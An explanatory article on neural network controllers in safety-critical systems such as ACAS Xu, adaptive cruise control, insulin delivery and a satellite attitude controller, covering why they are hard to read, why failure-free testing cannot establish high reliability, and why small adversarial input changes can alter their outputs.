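# Opaque neural network controllers and the risk of unsafe outputs on specific inputs

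## What is a neural network controller, and why use one where safety matters?

A neural network controller is a trained neural network whose output is, or directly selects, the command sent to a physical system, such as a car, aircraft, robot, satellite or insulin pump. Control engineers call this system the plant, and also use the word for its equations of motion. Engineers write the formulas or rules in a conventional controller and can justify each line, whereas training sets the thousands or billions of numbers in a neural network, so no engineer chose any of them for a stated reason.

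A neural network controller can perform well in every test and still give a dangerous command on an untested input. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards safe and robust neural network controllers at CERN*, describe the trade-off for accelerators and industrial plants. Conventional control needs handcrafted rules or difficult optimisation, but its behaviour is predictable because of how it is built. Neural networks can learn near-optimal control from existing data alone, but they sometimes behave unexpectedly.

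### The control loop

The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which the controller acts on the plant and then receives measurements of the resulting state. Adaptive cruise control is a small example. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition among programs that check such loops. It describes a car that holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives five numbers: the gap between the cars, their relative speed, the car's own speed, and the driver's two settings (cruising speed and time gap). The network outputs one number, an acceleration command, which the car applies unchanged until the next sample. Both cars move during that time, so the sensors measure the new state and the cycle repeats.

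Write x for the state, u for the command, N for the network and T for the time between samples. Then the loop is

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = N(x(kT)) from time kT until time (k+1)T,

where f stands for the plant's equations of motion and k counts the samples. Because the car holds each command, a bad one acts for the whole period before anything can correct it. The network's outputs also help determine its later inputs. A photo-labelling network that mislabels one picture is no worse off on the next, but a controller that brakes slightly late has changed the gap it must deal with a tenth of a second later.

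### What the network computes

Most of the research on safety proofs concerns feedforward ReLU networks. "Feedforward" means that values pass from input to output through a series of layers, with no memory of earlier inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the usual formula for the values in layer i:

Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Here V₁ is the list of inputs, Wᵢ is a table of weights and Bᵢ is a list of constants called biases. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds up the products and its bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The output layer often skips that last step so that outputs can be negative. For example, a network with one input x that adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes |x|, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. The graph of a larger network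 also consists of flat pieces joined along creases, but it has many more pieces.

Controllers differ a lot in their inputs and size. The cruise-control network is state-based, which means each input is a quantity with a name and a unit. An image-based controller takes camera pixels, which have no meaning individually. This difference matters for safety work because "the gap is under 50 metres" is an inequality on one input of a state-based network, but nobody has an inequality on pixels for "there is a pedestrian in the picture". As for size, the cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons, while NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which the company cuts to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored conference report.

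### How engineers train them, and why they bother

One way to train a neural network controller is to adjust it until its outputs match those of a conventional controller, the teacher. The usual motive is to reduce computation. Model predictive control, a common conventional method, predicts at every step how the plant would respond over a short horizon and solves an optimisation problem to choose the command. That is a lot of computation for a small medical device, whereas a trained copy needs only multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero. In one trial reviewed in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a network copy kept patients' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the original algorithm, and used a sixth of the computation.

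A more recent insulin controller, AIDANET, shrank the stored program from about 3500 Kb to 11 Kb. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports that 99% of its small automatic doses fell within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. A safety engineer would ask about the other 1%, and the review found no deviations when glucose was already below 70 mg/dL, when too much insulin would do the most harm. In the trial itself, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used the system for a week, which is too small a test to reveal a rare bad dose. They had no serious adverse events and spent slightly more time in the target glucose range than in a week of usual care (66.4% against 63.3%), but also more time below it (1.6%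 against 0.9%).

In reinforcement learning, the network tries out commands, usually in simulation, and training adjusts its weights to raise a numerical reward, so it needs no examples of correct commands. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that this works without an explicit model of the plant, which helps when the plant is hard to describe. But the resulting systems are not simpler. Across eight industrial designs, the learned versions had on average 25.7% more functional blocks than the conventional ones.

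The clearest recent example is a network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, by changing the speeds of three internal spinning wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained it entirely in simulation. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, which cover two consecutive states and the last command, and returns three wheel torques. It takes up about 105 kB. A first version controlled the satellite in orbit on 30 October 2025, and the final one followed that December. Lu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reports that the final network settled within one degree on every axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. This comparison favors the network, because InnoCube's mission had modest pointing requirements and its engineers never tuned the conventional controller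 for high performance. As a safeguard, they also included a separate monitor that would shut the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second.

The last reason to use a neural network comes from road driving, where nobody can write rules for everything a street may contain. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a system centred on one large learned model, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's driverless taxis now serve 14 cities. In California alone they completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Even so, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against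 relying on a single network from camera to steering wheel, because large models still make things up and a car doesn't get a second try. Waymo has a commercial interest in this warning, since its competitors sell that kind of system.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the research on proving networks safe uses one example, an experimental network version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the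 time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

The system's designers computed a table with a score for every advisory in every state on a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out version of that table with 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still needed over 2 GB. Older certified aircraft computers could handle perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so they trained a network to reproduce the scores.

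A network that closely matches the table's scores can still choose a different advisory, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. With an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then added a heavier penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others, and agreement rose to 90–94%. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, this network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, about 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. But it took 50 times as long to run, which is a problem when there may be 30 intruders and one second to decide.

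The remedy was to use 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, which solved the speed problem. But in a test with a revised table and 10 million new encounters, the first such array had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with the table's 1.47, although plots of its advisories looked much like the table's. Two corrections to the training reduced the array's rate to 1.45.

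Katz and colleagues tested their proof method on a set of networks that many others have used since. This set also has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons (300 in all) and five outputs. Each output is the score for one advisory, and the lowest score is best. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, so the set has about 600,000. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB, so networks needing under 3 MB could replace a table of over 2 GB.

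These networks were a research prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operational system uses certified tables, and the paper's results weaken the case for a network here. A binary decision diagram is a decision tree that stores identical branches only once. Converting the tables to these diagrams shrank each one from 944 MB to under 3 MB without changing any advisory, and the diagrams ran faster on average than the networks. However, they keep only the winning advisory and drop the scores, which the system needs when several intruders approach at once.

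Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it calls for a turn. Their tables have far more states than the one Julian and colleagues used, so some of that gap may come from comparing the networks with a table they were never trained to copy. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of the networks' error rate.

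### Specifications and bad inputs

Calling an output unsafe requires a specification, which states precisely which outputs are acceptable for a given set of inputs or starting states. For ACAS Xu, a specification for the network alone might require that it never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. The cruise-control specification in Sasaki and colleagues' report covers the whole loop. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, the lead car suddenly slows, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the following car's speed. At 30 metres a second, the minimum gap is 52 metres. A proof that the car meets this specification would not cover a starting gap of 60 metres, which is outside the specified range.

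Inputs can cause a controller to err for different reasons, one of which is sensor noise. During a wheel test on InnoCube, the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute but the satellite's attitude did not change, so the jump was only in the measurement. Engineers can often measure noise in advance. Djebko and colleagues recorded their sensors' noise in a vacuum chamber, then trained their controller with noise 1.2 times as large. ACAS Xu instead scores each advisory over a weighted set of states that the aircraft might be in.

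Unfamiliar conditions are a separate problem, because a situation can be unlike anything in training even when every sensor is accurate. InnoCube's wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, and the network handled this even though the training simulation had not included it. Djebko and colleagues still note that networks generally tend to do well on inputs between their training examples and fail on inputs outside that range.

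Then there is the deliberate attacker. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the network gives a wrong output. Sasaki and colleagues trace the worry to work by Szegedy and others, who changed images so little that a person would hardly notice and still made a well-trained network misclassify them. To make "slightly" exact, analysts set a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change to each input value that the analysis allows. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, then

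|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every input value j.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01, all at once and in any combination.

The same bound can describe sensor noise, provided no sensor errs by more than ε, so a proof that covers every x′ within the bound covers both noise and attacks. Tests with random noise cover less, because millions of trials may never include the one harmful combination of errors that an attacker would search for. Unfamiliar conditions mostly fall outside the bound. Fog changes nearly every pixel by far more than 0.01, and a wheel that doesn't respond to commands changes the plant itself.

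## Why can engineers not read or test a network until they trust it?

Engineers can print every weight in a neural network controller and could, given enough time, recompute any of its commands by hand. They still call it a black box because they cannot tell from reading the weights why it gives those commands or what it will do on an input nobody has tried.

Engineers write conventional safety software so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. For example, ACAS Xu must never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and directly ahead. In a conventional program, the reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with a threshold and check the threshold. In an ACAS Xu network, the reviewer cannot trace the requirement to particular weights, because meeting it depends on 13,305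 weights and biases together. No weight represents "close" or "ahead", and changing one to fix this encounter would also shift the scores in many others.

A person can read a very small network, such as the two-neuron one that computes |x|, because it has only two cases. A ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its value along) or off (it outputs zero), so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off combinations, each with its own linear formula for the output. Many of these combinations never occur, but nobody can work through the rest by hand. Katz and colleagues conclude that people cannot reason about large networks manually and that software has to check them.

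Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a network in a shorter form. Nearly all of them only describe the network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, without setting a limit on its behaviour for all inputs, and this difference matters for safety.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In the simplest kind, the value at pixel j is the gradient ∂S/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the output's score S(x) changes as that pixel changes. In a ReLU network, the gradient exactly describes how the score changes, but only within the linear piece of the function that contains the input. In a network that computes |x|, the gradient is 1 at x = 0.001 and −1 at x = −0.001, so an explanation made at the first input is wrong at the second.

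In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that reflects learning should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter with no trained network. Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the map's values no longer matched the original.

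Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the random-weights test to a newer image classifier. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and people can still draw the wrong conclusion from the map.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied the conclusions drawn from saliency maps of networks that learned to play video games by reinforcement learning. Like image-based controllers, these networks turn a stream of pictures into commands. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and trained networks are widely said to learn to aim the ball through a gap in the wall. A saliency map seemed to confirm this, because it was brightest around the gap. But when the researchers mirrored the brick pattern, the bright area did not move with the gap. They also collected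 46 claims about behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

A saliency map also covers only one input at a time, so even a correct one puts no limit on the command for the next image. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) attaches a proof to each explanation. Its program goes through the pixels one by one, using a verifier to check whether the output could change if the current pixel and every pixel already found irrelevant changed by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it could not, the pixel joins the irrelevant set. Otherwise, it becomes part of the explanation. In the paper's nine-pixel example, the explanation is pixels 4, 5 and 8. As long as those three stay fixed, no combination of changes up to ε in the other six can alter the output.

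This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no saliency map can do, but those inputs all lie close to one original image, and the next image needs a new proof. Wu and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits and to images from an aircraft-taxiing system.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to analyse. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether a ball is left of some point, until it reaches a command.

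VIPER first records the states the network reaches while controlling the system and the commands it gives, then fits a decision tree to them. The tree's mistakes lead it into states the network never reached. So VIPER runs the tree, looks up what the network would have done in each new state, adds those examples to the data and fits another tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. It also gives extra weight to states where a wrong command would do more harm, since a small tree can't match the network everywhere.

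The researchers tried it on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network never missed in 50 test games. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and also played perfectly. They then used an automatic solver to check the tree over a range of starting states, and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss.

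Bastani and colleagues traced the loss to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor command, added one node to correct it, and proved that the new tree never loses from any starting state in the range. The proof took under five seconds, but it applies only to the tree. VIPER copies the network only on sampled states, so the two can differ on any other state. In this case, the network did not lose from the starting state where the original tree lost. The researchers note that they had no way of knowing whether the network would lose from other starting states. An engineer who wants the benefit of the proof must therefore install the tree instead of the network.

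### Looking inside robot policies

Most recent work on explaining controllers concerns robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) contrast these policies with traditional robots, whose equations of motion and control anyone can inspect. They studied six policies over more than 420,000 runs. In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's internal values during one task, then wrote them into the same policy while it faced a different scene and instruction. With a policy called π0.5, the arm repeated the recorded task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes.

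They repeated the test on a real arm after moving the target object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm reached for the old position. This suggests that the recorded values represent a place on the table more than an object, which may explain why such policies often fail when somebody moves things slightly. The effect was weaker in two of the other policies, at 52% and 57%.

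That result is useful to a tester, who now knows to move the objects. But it comes from sampled runs and doesn't rule out other kinds of failure.

A second line of work tries to name what a policy's internal values represent. Researchers can't name the values one at a time, because each one mixes parts of many quantities. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one thing. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) names a feature "gripper about to close", for example, only if the gripper is about to close at least 90% of the time that the feature is active, including in runs set aside for checking.

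Some of these feature names describe real causes. In a policy called OpenVLA, forcing a movement feature to a high value drove the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movements. In π0.5, the same intervention had the opposite effect, and forcing up the feature for one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The features were good at detecting failing runs, and on π0.5 they caught 99% of simulated failures with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. They were much worse at identifying why a run failed, and on OpenVLA the stated type of failure was right in only 15 of 48 cases.

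Such features can also capture most of the variation in a policy's internal values and still leave out what the robot needs to do its job. One of Grant and colleagues' autoencoders, which averaged over the 50 steps of a planned movement, reproduced more than 95% of the variation in π0.5's internal values. When they put this reconstruction back into the policy, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Autoencoders that kept the steps separate did far better. Removing a single feature often had no effect (in 28–92% of the combinations they tried, depending on the policy), probably because several features carry the same information.

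Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that clean features may not exist, because a robot can succeed at a task without any general understanding of it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) call this young field significantly underexplored in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. So far its methods describe sampled behaviour, and none of these studies bounds a policy's commands on all inputs.

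### Should the controller be readable from the start?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a simplified explanation of a black box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the rest of the time, and the user can't tell when. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, and says the difference in accuracy is often small when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

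Some control problems support her view. Bastani and colleagues' simplest task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and a decision tree with a single yes-or-no question did this perfectly in tests. Harder problems need larger trees. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% below the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER on the same grounds, arguing that anyone can look up the rules behind a given command but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. With camera images, a tree that tests individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader, whatever its size.

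Engineers can instead accept an opaque network and get the guarantee from a proof about its outputs or from a monitor that can override it. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies of this approach and leaves explainability out of scope. Its supporters can point out that a readable controller can still be wrong. The 31-node Pong tree fit on one page and played perfectly in tests, but it took a solver to find the starting state from which it would lose.

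Rudin's side can reply that a guarantee covers only what somebody specified, while a person reading a small model may notice a fault nobody anticipated. A small model is also easier to repair, as the one-node fix to the Pong tree shows. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the readable models that work well for control are also the easiest to prove things about. If a controller has a handful of named inputs, engineers should probably try a small tree or a table first. When the input comes from cameras, they have little choice but to use a network and look for guarantees elsewhere.

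### What failure-free testing can show

If nobody can read the network, engineers can at least run it many times and count the failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how far this goes for ordinary software, and their argument applies equally to networks because it ignores what is inside the program. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

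1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, that limit is about 3 in 1,000.

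Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on this family of collision-avoidance systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a kind of failure never occurred in those encounters, its rate would be below 3/1,500,000, or 2 in a million per encounter. This bound holds only if each kind of encounter is as common in the simulations as in real flight. It also doesn't apply to collisions themselves, because the early network described in the previous section had roughly 190 near-collisions in a test of that size.

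Aviation needs far lower failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), a tester would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or 1,141,550 years, on average before failing. With ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

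They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they find and predicting the corrected program's reliability from the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The prospects are worse for a neural network because it has no separate faults to remove. Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so the result is a new program and, strictly, the count of failure-free trials starts again at zero.

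Simulation can speed up testing, but it only measures how often the controller fails in the simulator. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. This is practical today for a simple model of two aircraft, and Butler and Finelli's figures don't rule it out because they mostly assume testing at real-time speed. But if the simulator's designers left out one sensor fault that occurs once in a million hours, a simulated failure rate of one in a billion could be far too low. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability that can be claimed scientifically is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that very high reliability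 is hard to demonstrate this way.

### When somebody chooses the input

The figures above hold only if the test inputs are drawn at random from the conditions of real use. The failure rate p is then the share of real-use inputs on which the network fails. An attacker, however, chooses the input. If even one input causes a failure, and the attacker can find it and present it to the sensors, the attacker can make the network fail every time. Even a failure rate of one in a billion does not protect against this, because it measures only how often such inputs turn up by chance.

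Suppose a network has five inputs and fails only in a small region that covers a thousandth of each input's range. That region makes up (1/1000)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, of all possible inputs. If a tester runs 1.5 million trials spread evenly over the input space, the chance that any of them lands in the region is about 1.5 in a billion. The tester would almost certainly find no failures. That result would be accurate for random inputs, but it would offer no protection against an attacker who knew where the region was. Even without an attacker, a change in operating conditions can make the result misleading. A rare combination of speed and angle may become common when an aircraft moves to a busier airport, and the old failure probability would no longer apply.

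### Searching for failures

Testers can also choose inputs deliberately through falsification, a search for one simulated run that violates the specification. The search usually needs a measure of how close each run came to a violation. In the cruise-control example, the minimum gap at 30 metres a second is 52 metres, so a car with a gap of 55 metres has a margin of 3 metres. The search program simulates a run, records the smallest margin, changes the starting conditions and repeats, favouring changes that shrink the margin. If the margin falls below zero, the program has found a failure that engineers can replay and study.

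Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network to follow a runway's centreline in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They defined a range of runway scenarios and ran them in a flight simulator. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and some in which it left the runway. They then used these results to diagnose the faults and retrain the network.

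A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. A failure may lie in a region the search never reached, perhaps because the margin starts to shrink only when the inputs are very close to it. The tester also can't use the 3/n rule, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the trials aren't random draws from real use. A thousand unsuccessful searches may make engineers more confident, but don't let them estimate the risk.

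Coverage-guided testing tries to make the search more thorough. In conventional software, testers measure what fraction of the lines or branches their tests have run, and write more tests for the rest. For networks, a common substitute is the fraction of neurons that at least one test has switched on, and a program generates new inputs to raise it. This can expose faults that ordinary test data would miss, but a network can pass tests with full coverage and still break its specification on other inputs. For example, suppose the output of the earlier |x| network must never exceed 5. Inputs of 1 and −1 switch each neuron on once and off once, so these two tests achieve full coverage and both pass, but an input of 6 produces an output of 6, which breaks the specification.

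## Why can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?

The output of a ReLU network never jumps, because its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at their edges. A small enough change in the input therefore always produces a small change in the output. But the input change may have to be far smaller than a sensor's noise, or than the difference between two pictures that look identical to a person.

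Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a network that misclassified 2% of handwritten digits in an ordinary test. When they made a small change tailored to each picture, it misclassified all of them. Random noise of about the same size raised the error rate only to 2.2%. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for this sensitivity, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that the field still has no consensus.

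### Many small changes that add up

If a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, moving one input by 0.02 shifts the neuron's weighted sum by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If the inputs with positive weights all move up by 0.02 and those with negative weights all move down by 0.02, all 100 shifts are positive and the sum rises by 1.0. If each input instead moves up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical size of the total shift is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

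Tests with random noise therefore miss the worst case. The chance that 100 random moves all raise the output is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Even a rise of at least 0.5, half the worst case, would occur about once in 3.5 million trials.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial inputs exist mainly because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In a linear function with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output shifts the output by εmn. If the directions are random, the typical shift grows only with √n. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, the worst-case shift is about 388 times the typical random one. For the five inputs of an ACAS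 Xu network, it is only about twice as large, and random changes would all line up about once in 32 tries.

Their best evidence was a classifier with no hidden layers, which told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. Adding random noise to the training pictures, instead of aligned changes, gave little protection. A network trained this way still misread 86.2% of the altered pictures, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

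Later work accepted the arithmetic but rejected the stronger claim, often made alongside it, that a network is effectively linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim and found that a picture and its altered copy usually lie on different linear pieces of the network. It also found more boundaries between pieces in the harmful direction than in a random one.

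A recent proof shows that the high number of inputs can be enough to cause the problem, even before any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks of the kind used for images, with random weights and a yes-or-no answer given by the sign of the output. They proved that three things are very likely:

- the output lies between −a and a, for some constant a
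- its slope at the input is at least C, another constant
- the slope changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The slope therefore stays at or above 2C/3 over that distance, so the output can change by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a. The sign flips and the answer changes. The distance 2a/C doesn't grow with the number of inputs d, but the length of a typical image, taken as a list of numbers, grows with √d, so the harmful change shrinks relative to the image, roughly as 1/√d. The proof covers smooth versions of ReLU, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that it extends to ReLU itself.

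### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Training can also make a network rely on patterns that small changes can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help to predict the right label. Training rewards accuracy, so the network uses them. Let f(x) be the strength of such a pattern in picture x, and let the label y be 1 or −1. The pattern is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is fragile if changes within the perturbation bound can push that average below zero, so that the pattern points to the wrong label.

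To test this, they slightly altered each training picture so that an existing network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The only thing connecting the altered dog with the label "cat" was the small change, so that change must have carried a pattern that real cats share.

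This would also explain why an input altered to fool one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this in two networks trained on separate halves of the digit data. When they enlarged the changes made to fool one network, the other misread 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) has since found such patterns in medical pictures. They can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identified unaltered test pictures on which fragile patterns led standard networks to wrong answers, while networks trained to resist small changes did better. A steering network could fail in the same way if, for example, a faint road texture accompanied left bends in its training data.

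But fragile patterns can't explain every case, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed they did. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs that exploit such patterns from inputs that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Two recent papers look for a cause in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than a layer has numbers to hold them, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 1,000 class scores from a list of 512 numbers. The features have to share directions in that list, so when the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

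aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every other feature i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so it stays small. A chosen change can raise many features slightly, in a combination that ordinary inputs never produce, and the errors then add up as they did in the 100-input neuron.

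Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control this sharing. The harmful input changes matched those they had predicted from the interference, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random changes score 0 and a perfect match scores 1. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network fragile, but that networks can also become fragile in other ways.

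Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of networks' fragility to small input changes. In their toy networks, which represented 100 features with 20 neurons, fragility mostly rose with superposition, and training on altered inputs reduced both. But in a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. These results do not establish that superposition is the main cause in large networks.

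### Regions with little training data

Training examples cover very little of the input space. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of any one kind of object vary in only about 20 independent ways. The data barely constrain how the network responds when a picture changes in other ways. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues similarly guessed that errors lie in pockets that random tests almost never land in, but that are so numerous that nearly every test picture has one nearby.

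More training may do little to move these errors away from the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing size separates most of them, but some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, so the network also needs a feature that varies much less across the data, such as a beak. Training fits low-variance features slowly, which leaves the boundary between the two answers close to the data.

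Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, calculated how slow training can be for a network with two neurons and only two training examples, the inputs −1 and 1, which have opposite labels. The boundary between the two labels is safest at 0, as far as possible from both examples. Training moves it there, but from almost every starting point its distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

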